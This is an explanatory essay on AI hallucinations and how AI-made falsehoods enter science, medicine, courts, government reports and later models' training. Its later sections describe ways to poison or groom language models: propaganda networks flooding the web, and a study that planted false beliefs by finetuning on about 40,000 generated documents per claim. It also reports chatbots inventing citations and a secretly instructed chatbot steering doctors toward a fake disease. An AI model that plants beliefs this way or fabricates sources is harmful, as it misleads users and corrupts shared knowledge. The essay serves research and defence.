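A user who doubts one chatbot's answer can easily ask another. The more often the two make the same mistakes, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that the answer is right.

Language models often give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

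Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people answering independently would agree on them more often than random picking predicts. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the figures, since good models would agree on correct answers that were marked wrong. Neither point makes the agreement more useful to someone who doesn't know the answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

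Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If $n$ forecasters are equally good and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For the three models this comes to about 1.2. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1.

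Repetition across models does, however, seem to be some evidence that a reference is real. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models and searched for them in three scholarly databases. Of the titles that a single model named, 16.5% matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those that two models named and 95.6% of those that three or more named.

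Agreement clearly helped, but the improvement is smaller than it looks. The 16.5% covers only titles that no other model gave, which include most of the invented ones, so it isn't the accuracy of a typical model. The databases confirmed about 58% of all the references. Many of the failures were also real papers with slightly wrong details, and a garbled title is unlikely to appear in the same form twice.

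Both results can hold because the number of possible wrong answers differs. A multiple-choice question has only a few, but there are endless plausible titles for a paper on hedgehogs and bells, so two models that invent one will rarely invent the same one. Suppose each of two models is right 60% of the time, and let $c$ be the probability that their answers match when both are wrong. If their errors fall on different questions by chance, the probability that a shared answer is right is

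$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2\,c}$$

If they always fail on the same questions, it is $0.6/(0.6+0.4c)$. The table gives both results for three values of $c$.

| Chance that two wrong answers match ($c$) | Errors fall independently | Both fail on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.96% | 99.93% |
| 60% | 79% | 71% |
| 100% | 69% | 60% |

Agreement is excellent evidence when wrong answers almost never match, even if the models have the same gaps in their knowledge. In the bottom right cell, agreement adds nothing to the 60% the user would get from one model.

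Invented answers match more often when there are fewer plausible candidates. Package names are much shorter than titles, and all five of the models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 names. Wrong answers also match when models draw on the same false source. Several models may have learned the same myth in training, or the phantom reference, which hundreds of papers cite. (Whether they also learn falsehoods that earlier models produced is a separate question.)

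Search could have a similar effect. Naser tested mid-tier and smaller models without it, so they had to produce references from memory. Search should make invented references rarer, but if three chatbots find the same article containing the hedgehog reference, they will give the same false title, and their agreement adds no evidence beyond the article itself. A database search may not expose the error either, because some invented references are now in the databases. A user can learn more by opening the pages the chatbots cite and checking whether any of them leads to the paper itself.

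## AI-made falsehoods in science, medicine, courts and government

Some references to papers that nobody wrote now have entries in scholarly databases. Journals rely on reviewers to catch falsehoods, and courts and governments have their own checks, but falsehoods from language models have got past all three. There are good records of how these falsehoods got in, but far fewer of anyone continuing to rely on them.

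### 111 million references

AI-made falsehoods can be counted most reliably in science, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dating from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from a random tenth of recent papers in PubMed Central and from three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before a journal has reviewed them: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

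A program searched for each title in an index built from two large catalogues of scholarly work and found 95.1% of them. Many of the rest were newspaper articles, web pages or titles the program had extracted badly. The researchers used a language model to remove the non-academic sources and clean up the titles, then searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% of references that were still unmatched.

A reference that remains unmatched after all this may still be real. It could be a conference talk from 1987 or a book in Estonian. Papers from before ChatGPT also had unmatched references, and the rate stayed fairly level until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat that rate as ordinary error and count only the excess. Suppose, hypothetically, that one month's papers contain 100,000 references. If 1% of references were unmatched before chatbots and 1.4% are unmatched now, the excess is 400.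 The method estimates that 400 of the 1,400 unmatched references are inventions, but it can't identify which ones.

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues assumed that these trends continued to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 invented references across the four collections in 2025. "About 150,000" would better reflect the uncertainty, because the last months are a projection and nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the count is scaled up from a sample.

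Zhao and colleagues consider this a lower bound, partly because they checked only titles. They also accepted an unmatched title as genuine if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. This is sensible for obscure books, but it makes the method most likely to miss the fabricated references that have spread furthest. For example, it would have accepted the phantom reference from Elsevier's template, which hundreds of papers cite.

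The estimate might be too high, because recent papers cite recent work, some of which the catalogues may not have listed yet. Those real references would raise the unmatched rate, although the search in Google Scholar should have found many of them. Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggests that a language model helped to write them, and in the arXiv subfields with more such papers (a correlation of 0.44). A delay in cataloguing wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, but the fields that use chatbots most may also cite the newest work. On balance, language models are very probably the main cause of the rise.

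Invented references are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1. Most of the authors involved therefore seem to have cited mostly real work and failed to check one or two references. They also tended to have published less than others in their field. The real researchers named in invented references tended to be prominent, with 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. The made-up paper by "N. Nanda" from NeurIPS fits this description.

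### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators reject some submissions, with help from automated screening, and Zhao and colleagues were able to examine 30,981 of the rejected manuscripts. By August 2025 these contained invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the invented references got through. The two figures are compatible because rejected manuscripts make up a small part of what people submit. If they contain about 6% of all the references, even a rate 4.5 times as high puts only about a fifth of the inventions in them. Checking reference lists isn't the moderators' job in any case, so they were catching these manuscripts for other faults.

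To see whether peer review removes invented references, Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central. They found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This figure may make the journals look a little worse than they are, because some of the unmatched references are presumably real but obscure sources that there was no reason to remove, and because the comparison excludes preprints that journals rejected. Still, a journal that routinely looked up every reference would surely have removed more than 15%. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had markedly fewer invented references and the least influential tenth had more, but among the rest a journal's influence made no consistent difference.

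Fabricated references in published papers pass into Google Scholar, which lists works cited in other papers even when it hasn't found the works themselves. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries for works that don't exist have multiplied since 2024.

Retraction, the usual corrective in science, doesn't work for an invented paper because no journal published it. The people named as its authors may not even know about it. Journals whose articles cite the paper could correct the reference lists, but most editors probably won't bother for one invented reference among fifty real ones.

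These figures count titles and don't measure what anyone did after reading them. Authors usually add a reference to support a sentence, and that sentence may be true even if the reference is invented. Zhao and colleagues think that citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't contain is more common and harder to detect.

### A disease from Gothenburg

Bixonimania is a fake condition that supposedly makes the eyelids dark and sore after too much blue light from screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented it to show her students how false information gets into chatbots. Chris Stokel-Walker reported the story in *Nature* in April 2026.

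In March 2024 Osmanovic Thunström's team began posting about the disease on the blogging site Medium. By 13 April, according to Stokel-Walker, chatbots were repeating claims about it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on his report, quotes Microsoft's Copilot as calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini gave blue light as the cause. The team posted two preprints only after this, on 26 April and 6 May.

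The preprints were obviously fake. At least one of them stated, "This entire paper is made up." Their lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and his listed university doesn't exist. They acknowledged colleagues aboard the starship Enterprise and funding from a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*.

In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI*, an interview in Scientific American, Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to training. Developers train models on Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages, and she planted her pages where its programs would collect them. But she also recalls that the chatbots picked up the blog posts immediately. Copilot's answer came only about four weeks after the first posts, and a developer needs months to collect text, train a model and release it. Copilot searched the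 web before answering, so it most likely found the posts that way. The April answers can't have come from the preprints, which weren't online yet.

If so, the experiment shows that a chatbot with a search engine will repeat an unreliable page. It is much weaker evidence about what models learn in training.

### What the chatbots added

People wrote the falsehood in this case, as they did with *Encanto 2*, so it isn't obvious that the chatbots hallucinated. Gemini's statement about blue light was a hallucination in the broad sense, but if Gemini had found the posts, it wasn't one by Bang and colleagues' standard.

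Other details are harder to classify. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* reports that one chatbot said the condition affects one in 90,000 people. If the model made that figure up, it is a hallucination by almost any definition. But one of the Medium posts was titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", so the figure may have come from the hoax too.

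The chatbots also applied the false claim to particular people. When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids to them, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen. No page contained the suggestion that she might have the disease, but it was a reasonable inference from a false premise, and a doctor who trusted the same page might have made it.

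Once the preprints were online, a chatbot could also misrepresent them. A model that received the sentence "This entire paper is made up" and still presented the disease as real would have been unfaithful to its source, which is a hallucination under even the strictest definition. However, search tools often pass only extracts of a page to the model, and the extract might have left that sentence out.

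The hoax was also written in clinical language. A title about "periorbital hyperpigmentation on the palpebrae" sounds more credible than one about screens turning eyelids pink. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues that put 3.4 million prompts to 20 language models. The models' safety filters couldn't reliably distinguish true claims from fabricated ones when both were written in familiar clinical language.

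### One sentence in a dermatology paper

On 27 November 2024 the medical journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of dark circles under the eyes, or periorbital melanosis (POM), in 250 patients at a hospital in northern India. The paper's discussion section described bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the second preprint.

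Very little depended on that sentence. Banchhor and colleagues sorted all 250 patients into four established types of the condition, and bixonimania wasn't among them, so no patient received the false diagnosis. The sentence did support a neighbouring claim, though. The study found that patients with severe dark circles spent more time at screens than those with mild ones, an average of 6.6 hours compared with 3.1, and a disease caused by screens made this look less surprising. (Only 11 patients had severe dark circles.)

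Osmanovic Thunström told the fact-checking site SEE Check that the dermatologists probably asked a chatbot for rare conditions to include, then checked that the reference looked legitimate without reading the paper. This is a guess, but it fits the evidence, since anyone who had read the preprint would have come across the starship. She also thinks the Cureus paper made chatbots more confident in the disease, because it now appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it, and chatbots had started repeating claims about the disease seven months before the paper came out.

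Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it and a week before Stokel-Walker's report appeared. The server also took down the preprints. In April, according to Straight Arrow News, Perplexity still described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT called it probably made up or fringe. When the site ran its own test a month later, Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT didn't mention the disease when asked about dark circles or sore eyes. All three answered that it wasn't real when asked about it directly.

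So the correction worked, at least in those chatbots. The retraction may have contributed, but a chatbot that searched for "bixonimania" in May 2026 would have found many pages about what was by then a famous hoax. It would find no such coverage of an invented disease that appeared in one paper and never attracted a journalist.

### A planted diagnosis in Lille

In the bixonimania case, the people who accepted the falsehood were writing a paper. In *Hallucination by proxy in LLM-assisted differential diagnosis* (2026), Bastien Le Guellec and colleagues at Lille University Hospital and elsewhere tested what doctors do with an invented disease when making a diagnosis. Yamashita (2026) describes the study for the Japanese site ITmedia.

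The researchers asked 41 doctors to interpret brain scans with the help of a chatbot. They had secretly instructed the chatbot to offer "neurocadmiumatosis", a condition that doesn't exist, as the most likely diagnosis. The doctors then wrote a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that might explain what they saw.

Of the 41 doctors, 18 (44%) listed neurocadmiumatosis. All 18 were among the 26 with at most six months' training in neuroradiology, the reading of brain and spine scans. None of the 15 with more training listed it. If training made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. But with only 15 doctors in the more experienced group, their true rate of acceptance could be as high as about 18%.

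Of the 18 doctors who accepted the invented disease, 15 still ranked the correct diagnosis first and put neurocadmiumatosis second or third. Their median confidence in it was 37%, compared with 80% for their first choice. The chatbot's help raised the doctors' overall accuracy from 52% to 61%, and those who accepted the invented disease improved as much as those who rejected it.

This is less alarming than the 44% figure alone would suggest, but 37% is still high confidence in a disease that doesn't exist. In a hospital, even a diagnosis ranked third can lead to a blood test or a worrying conversation with the patient. The study shows that inexperienced doctors can pick up an invented disease from a chatbot, but not how often chatbots suggest one, because the researchers planted it.

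*Doctors vs. Algorithms* offers some indirect evidence on whether doctors would treat patients on the strength of such advice. In that experiment, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses, whatever they thought of AI in general, and they also judged the drug more effective in them. The physicians' own observations should have corrected the label, but on the whole they didn't. The evidence is indirect because the system wasn't a chatbot and the error was a wrong label rather than an invented disease.

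### Two thousand court decisions

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The database held 1,545 by 4 June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Vaquill, a legal technology company, counted 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them from the United States. The database has grown by about five decisions a day so far in 2026.

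Charlotin includes a decision only if the court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so nearly all the entries on the list are falsehoods that somebody caught. The list also contains a few doubtful cases. In one from Missouri, a lawyer's brief had names, dates and citations that were completely wrong, and the court refused to believe that these were typing errors. It later accepted a technical audit suggesting that a person had made the errors without AI.

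Nearly all the entries concern documents submitted to a court by lawyers or people representing themselves. The falsehoods usually went no further than those documents. For example, a tribunal in British Columbia declined to consider a claim of fraud because it relied on a "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act" that didn't exist. Other courts have issued warnings or fines.

Courts have an advantage over journals in catching invented citations, since every party has an opponent with a reason to check them. The advantage disappears when the opponent can't afford a lawyer. A federal judge in Connecticut made this point in November 2025, when she or her staff had to find the invented cases a lawyer had cited because the other side had no lawyer to do it. She fined the lawyer $500.

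The output of specialist legal software still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and others in which legal research tools that use retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Some courts have responded with rules that require checking. One rule the library quotes requires verification that "the legal authorities identified" in a filing "exist and are accurately cited".

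### When the judge signs it

A falsehood matters much more once it is in a ruling. The clearest example is *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case. The husband got the divorce after notifying his wife only through a published notice. She asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that this notice was improper. The court refused, in an order that relied on two cases that didn't exist. The husband's lawyer seems to have drafted the order for the judge, which is common practice in American courts.

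The wife appealed and pointed this out. Her husband's lawyer replied with a brief that cited eleven more cases that were invented or irrelevant, and used one of the invented ones to support a request for legal fees. On 30 June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order, cancelling its legal effect, and sent the case back to the trial court. It also fined the lawyer $2,500. The appeal judges inferred from the errors that someone had used generative AI, though nobody had admitted it. They didn't decide whether the wife was right about the notice.

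Two federal judges withdrew their own orders a few weeks later. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. A defence lawyer wrote to tell him that the ruling misstated the outcomes of several cases and contained quotations that didn't appear in the decisions it cited. Neals withdrew the ruling on 23 July, 23 days after issuing it. By then, lawyers in a separate shareholder case had already cited it to support their argument.

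Judge Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. His order named people who weren't parties to the case and quoted words that weren't in the law. After the state's lawyers asked about these errors, he replaced the order with a corrected version.

Neither judge explained the errors until October 2025, after questions from Senator Charles Grassley. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for legal research, and a clerk in Wingate's office had used Perplexity to help draft the order. Both drafts went out before the usual checks.

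In the Georgia order, the invented cases were part of the stated reason for ruling against the wife. In the New Jersey federal order, by contrast, the errors were mostly false statements about real cases. The federal judge in Mississippi kept the same result in his corrected order and blocked the law again in August, so his decision evidently hadn't depended on the errors.

Such errors also happen outside the United States. Charlotin's database lists an order that Colombia's Supreme Court quashed in November 2025 because a judge, apparently using AI, had relied on two false quotations from earlier cases.

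### Why a mistaken order still binds

The wife in Georgia couldn't ignore the trial court's refusal until the appeal court acted, even though part of its basis was fictional. A ruling contains an argument, but it is also an official act. Its force comes from the judge's authority over the case and from the procedure, so it can still bind the parties when its premises are false or the judge gets the law wrong.

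This principle has a practical basis, since the losing side nearly always thinks the judge made a mistake. If it could ignore an order on that ground, no order would settle anything. The US Supreme Court applied the principle severely in *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967). Martin Luther King and others had marched in defiance of a court order that rested on a city ordinance of very doubtful legality. The Court upheld their contempt convictions because they should have asked a court to lift the order before marching.

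The main exception is an order from a court that had no power over the case or the people in it. Such an order is void from the start. The wife in Georgia argued that the invented cases made the order void. The appeal court vacated it instead, which gave her much the same result. That decision did not establish that anyone may disregard an order with a false citation.

Time limits on challenging a judgment make undetected inventions more serious. In American civil cases, the losing side usually has about 30 days to appeal. A federal court can reopen a final judgment because of a mistake or an opponent's fraud, but normally only if someone asks within a year. After that, a judgment that relied on an invented case can remain in force permanently, and the losing side still has to pay or move out.

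A vacated order has no legal effect, but its text remains. Legal databases keep decisions that discuss invented cases, and a student who finds a case name in one of them could take it for a real citation. To prevent this, one publisher placed an editor's note at the top of a Tennessee decision from November 2025, warning that some of the citations don't exist. The publisher kept those citations because they belong to the official record, but removed their links. Google Scholar has no such label for the references that Zhao and colleagues found there.

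### Reports that kept their conclusions

Governments have published invented references too. Zhao and colleagues mention the best-known case, a report on children's health by a commission under the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The White House released it on 22 May 2025. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the studies it cited didn't exist. One was attributed to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who said she hadn't written it.

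The White House blamed "formatting issues" and released a version with different references. The health department said the substance of the report was unchanged. Officials didn't say whether anyone had used a chatbot, but some web addresses in the references contained a tag that OpenAI's software adds.

The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's employment department on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited nonexistent academic work. It also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. In October 2025 the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model but kept the same recommendations. Deloitte repaid part of its fee of about A$440,000.

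In 2024 Alaska's education commissioner, Deena Bishop, used a chatbot to help draft a resolution on restricting mobile phones in schools. The Alaska Beacon found that the document cited nonexistent studies and attributed them to real journals. Bishop said that she had noticed the problem and sent the state education board corrected references before it met. But the department later distributed a version that still contained some of the errors, and Bishop said this was the version the board had adopted.

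In all three cases the references were corrected but the decision stood. The conclusions may have had enough support without the invented studies. There is real research on phones in schools, for instance. Or the officials may have already made up their minds and wanted references to go with the result, in which case real references wouldn't have affected the decision either. A reader can't tell which from the corrected document. Either way, the invented studies don't seem to have led anyone to adopt a policy they would otherwise have rejected.

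### Whether anyone kept relying on them

A falsehood is entrenched when people or institutions rely on it and ordinary correction no longer removes it. In several of these cases, people or institutions have relied on the falsehood to some degree, but no case clearly meets both conditions.

| Falsehood | How long it stood | What removed it | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bixonimania in Cureus | 16 months | retraction | a sentence in the discussion |
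| Cases in *Shahid v. Esaam* | until the appeal | the appeal court's ruling | the refusal to reopen a divorce |
| Quotations in the CorMedix ruling | 23 days | the judge's withdrawal | part of the reasoning for letting a lawsuit continue |
| Studies in the US health report | about a week | a revised version | apparently no conclusion |
| Invented papers in Google Scholar | many are still there | no routine procedure | unknown |

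The top four rows describe falsehoods that became known because a scientist, a journalist or an opposing lawyer exposed them. If a court had relied on an invented case and nobody had noticed, the ruling would look like any other, and Charlotin couldn't list it. These rows therefore don't show what share of all falsehoods gets corrected, because nobody knows the total. There is an estimate of the total for invented references in scientific papers, and most of those references remained in the papers.

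There has also been little time for a chatbot's invention to become established as fact, since the steep rise in invented references began only in mid-2024. The claim about β amyloid in muscle that Greenberg studied gained its misleading support over many years and hundreds of papers. A comparable case that began with a chatbot might not be visible yet.

To find an AI-made falsehood that has become an established fact, researchers would have to follow a single false claim rather than count references. They would need to show that people based decisions on it and kept doing so after someone published a correction. They could reasonably start with the invented entries in Google Scholar, since no editor or judge is responsible for removing them and each new citation makes them look more genuine.

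## Whether later models learn the falsehoods back

The invented references in Google Scholar could also spread without any author citing them, if new language models learn them and repeat them to users. This could happen if a model invented the hedgehog paper, a user published the reference in an article, a crawler (a program that copies web pages) collected the article, the developer's filters let it through, and a later model stated the reference again.

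The falsehood can get back to users through search or through training. A chatbot with a search tool can find the article within days or weeks, as Copilot probably did with the blog posts about bixonimania, but it loses that source if the article disappears. Training takes months and makes the claim part of the model's weights, where nobody can delete it the way they would delete a page.

### From the chat window to the training text

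Many falsehoods presumably never leave the chat, but a lot of generated text ends up online. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026. They estimate that in August 2026, 24% of the pages a crawler could collect contained text that a language model had written or edited. This share was growing by about 8 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points in 2023 and 2024. It was highest (27.5%) on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, and lowest (11.6%) on the best connected ones.

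The pages came from Common Crawl, which developers use for training, so later models may well learn from this text. But the figures don't measure falsehood, because a page counts even if a roofer only asked a chatbot to tidy up an accurate description of his services.

Developers filter the text they collect before training on it. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, points out that OpenAI and many other developers don't give precise details of their training data, so outsiders can't tell how many falsehoods get through. Developers could remove text that seems to come from a language model, but this is hard to do well. A detector that Visokay and colleagues used for English pages caught only 15% of the generated text in a test in other languages. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting such text in training data, notes that earlier studies of the problem gave developers no way to judge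 an unlabelled collection.

Even a perfect detector would be the wrong tool, because it would remove the roofer's accurate page and keep an article that a person wrote without help, including its hedgehog reference.

### One page can be enough for a search

A chatbot can pick up a falsehood from far fewer copies through search than through training, since it can repeat a claim it found on a single page. Chatbots don't cite most of the pages they find, though. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the pages its searches returned, Claude 19.9%, DeepSeek 34.1% and Grok 1.8%. The rate depends heavily on the setting, since a Grok model cited 25.5% in a separate test. A page can also influence an answer without being cited.

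Grokipedia is the clearest case of one model's text reaching users through another model. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the online encyclopedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), its Grok model writes and revises the articles and assembles their citations. ChatGPT was citing Grokipedia within about three months of the launch. *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk's Grokipedia in Factual Answers*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that ChatGPT repeated discredited claims about Richard Evans, a historian who testified against the Holocaust denier David Irving. ChatGPT also made stronger allegations than Wikipedia does about links between the Iranian state and a telephone company.

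The Guardian tested ChatGPT and found, according to Gizmodo, that it didn't cite Grokipedia on subjects where the site was known to be misleading, but did on more obscure ones. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes a report in The Verge that Google's and Microsoft's chatbots had begun to cite the site too, though it remained a minor source overall. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources and applies safety filters.

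These reports show that text generated by one company's model can reach users of another's, but they don't show whether Grok invented the false claims or copied them from pages that people wrote. The claims about Evans were evidently circulating before Grok produced them, since someone had already discredited them.

### Where reliable pages are missing

Propaganda is a harder test because its writers want chatbots to repeat it. In early 2025, researchers warned of "LLM grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with false stories so that language models will pick them up. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, is doing this. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's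 claims in 33% of answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put 13 questions about such claims to four chatbots, asking each one four times in each of two cities, and got 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Links to the network appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used them to support a falsehood. About a third of the other 30 presented the network's sites as one side of "conflicting reports", which does little to warn readers about them.

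They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, choosing obscure ones that would get past safety filters, and including in its count answers that flagged the claim as disinformation. Their own sample is small, and all the answers date from one day in April 2025.

Nearly all 34 answers with links responded to very specific questions about subjects that hardly anyone except the network had written about, such as supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute these answers to "data voids", subjects with few reliable pages, rather than to successful grooming. The two explanations are compatible, since Lawfare describes propagandists exploiting such gaps, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create them deliberately.

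Nobody else writes about an invented reference or disease until someone notices the mistake, so the false page may be the only one on the subject. By contrast, when a writer for UTS (2025), an Australian university, informally tried two of NewsGuard's questions on ChatGPT and Copilot, both called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. They could do this because fact-checkers had covered those claims. A newer chatbot that checks its sources more carefully might find no author page or journal listing for the hedgehog paper and treat the paper as suspect, but there is little systematic evidence on how often this happens.

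### How often a model has to see a claim

A model seldom learns a claim from a single page of training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more of these documents, and the evidence suggests that the documents caused the improvement. Letting models search for documents reduced this dependence. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed one model, OLMo, through its training and found that recall rose roughly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency. On that pattern, going from 10 mentions to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

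These studies concern true facts, but pretraining works the same way on false ones. A model is therefore unlikely to learn a hedgehog reference that appears in five articles, but it could more easily learn Elsevier's much-cited phantom reference.

Invented titles are also less likely to accumulate, because two models rarely invent the same one. A thousand inventions may leave a thousand different titles on the web, each mentioned once. Falsehoods are most likely to accumulate when many models produce them in the same form, as with common myths or the package names that all five of Churilov's models invented.

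### Cakes at 450 degrees

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly a model can learn a falsehood from documents that other models wrote. Their 24 false claims ranged from plausible news (that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries) to bad physics (that gravity follows an inverse cube law). For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that took it for granted. The researchers then trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

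One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model applied the claim or only repeated it, Slocum and colleagues gave it tasks where the temperature mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested the other claims in the same way. The trained models usually acted on the falsehoods, except for some of the most absurd ones.

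The researchers next told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The trained models mostly kept to the claim and sometimes argued back. Longer reasoning made little difference, and models changed sides partway through in at most about 10% of cases. In one example, a model cited 350°F as the common advice but still chose 450°F.

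Training instilled absurd claims less firmly. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the mistake when asked to criticise a text containing it.

When Slocum and colleagues put the claims in the prompt instead of training on them, the model used them at first but often dropped them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found a similar weakness even after training models to accept facts from their prompts. A search tool also adds text to the prompt, so it may be easier for a user to argue a chatbot out of a falsehood it has just found online than one it learned in training.

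Models typically began to learn the false claims at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. That is a lot for an accidental falsehood, but a determined propagandist could afford it, since generating all 40,000 documents cost about $80 per claim. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents many times worked about as well.

In one version, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened models' belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the plausible ones. If ordinary training works in the same way, a retraction notice at the top of a paper might not stop a model from learning the paper's claims. This result doesn't apply to a page that argues against a claim, because the documents in this test asserted the claim everywhere below the notice.

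The experiment made learning a falsehood easier than usual. Half the training documents concerned a single claim, they were consistent with each other, and the model saw them after the rest of its training. In pretraining, a few thousand documents would be a tiny part of the text, and other documents might contradict them.

However, the claims that models learned best were those to which the original model had already given a relatively high probability. A hallucination had a high enough probability under some model for that model to produce it, so a similar model may learn it more readily than it would learn an arbitrary falsehood. Nobody seems to have tested this by training models on another model's actual hallucinations.

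### A phrase from a badly scanned page

There is no laboratory method called "vegetative electron microscopy", though the phrase sounds like one. It probably came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, with "vegetative" in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that read straight across the page would have joined them. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* says this explanation was suggested by Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraud in scientific papers. A chemist pointed the phrase out online in November 2022, and Magazinov found it in several other papers.

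Researchers at Queensland University of Technology also found the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in the output of GPT-3 and later language models, including Claude 3.5, but not in that of older ones. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports that the researchers consider Common Crawl a likely route into the models and call such a phrase a "digital fossil".

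This shows that a mistake can survive collection, filtering and training, and persist from one generation of models to the next. However, the mistake came from a scan, so the case doesn't show the first step of the loop, in which a model produces the falsehood. It is also unclear how many of the papers that use the phrase got it from a chatbot.

Correction was slow in both journals and models. ZME Science reports that Elsevier at first defended the phrase's use in one of its journals and later issued a correction. A developer could delete every document containing the phrase from the training data, but ADM+S notes that this would also remove the articles explaining that it is nonsense. Developers can also search only for phrases that someone has already recognised as mistakes.

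### A loop inside training

A model can also learn its own falsehoods without anyone publishing them. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often train them by rewarding a correct final answer, whatever the reasoning contains. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly names Mount Everest after claiming in its reasoning that the mountain is in Arizona. The reward makes the model more likely to repeat the false claim as well as the correct answer.

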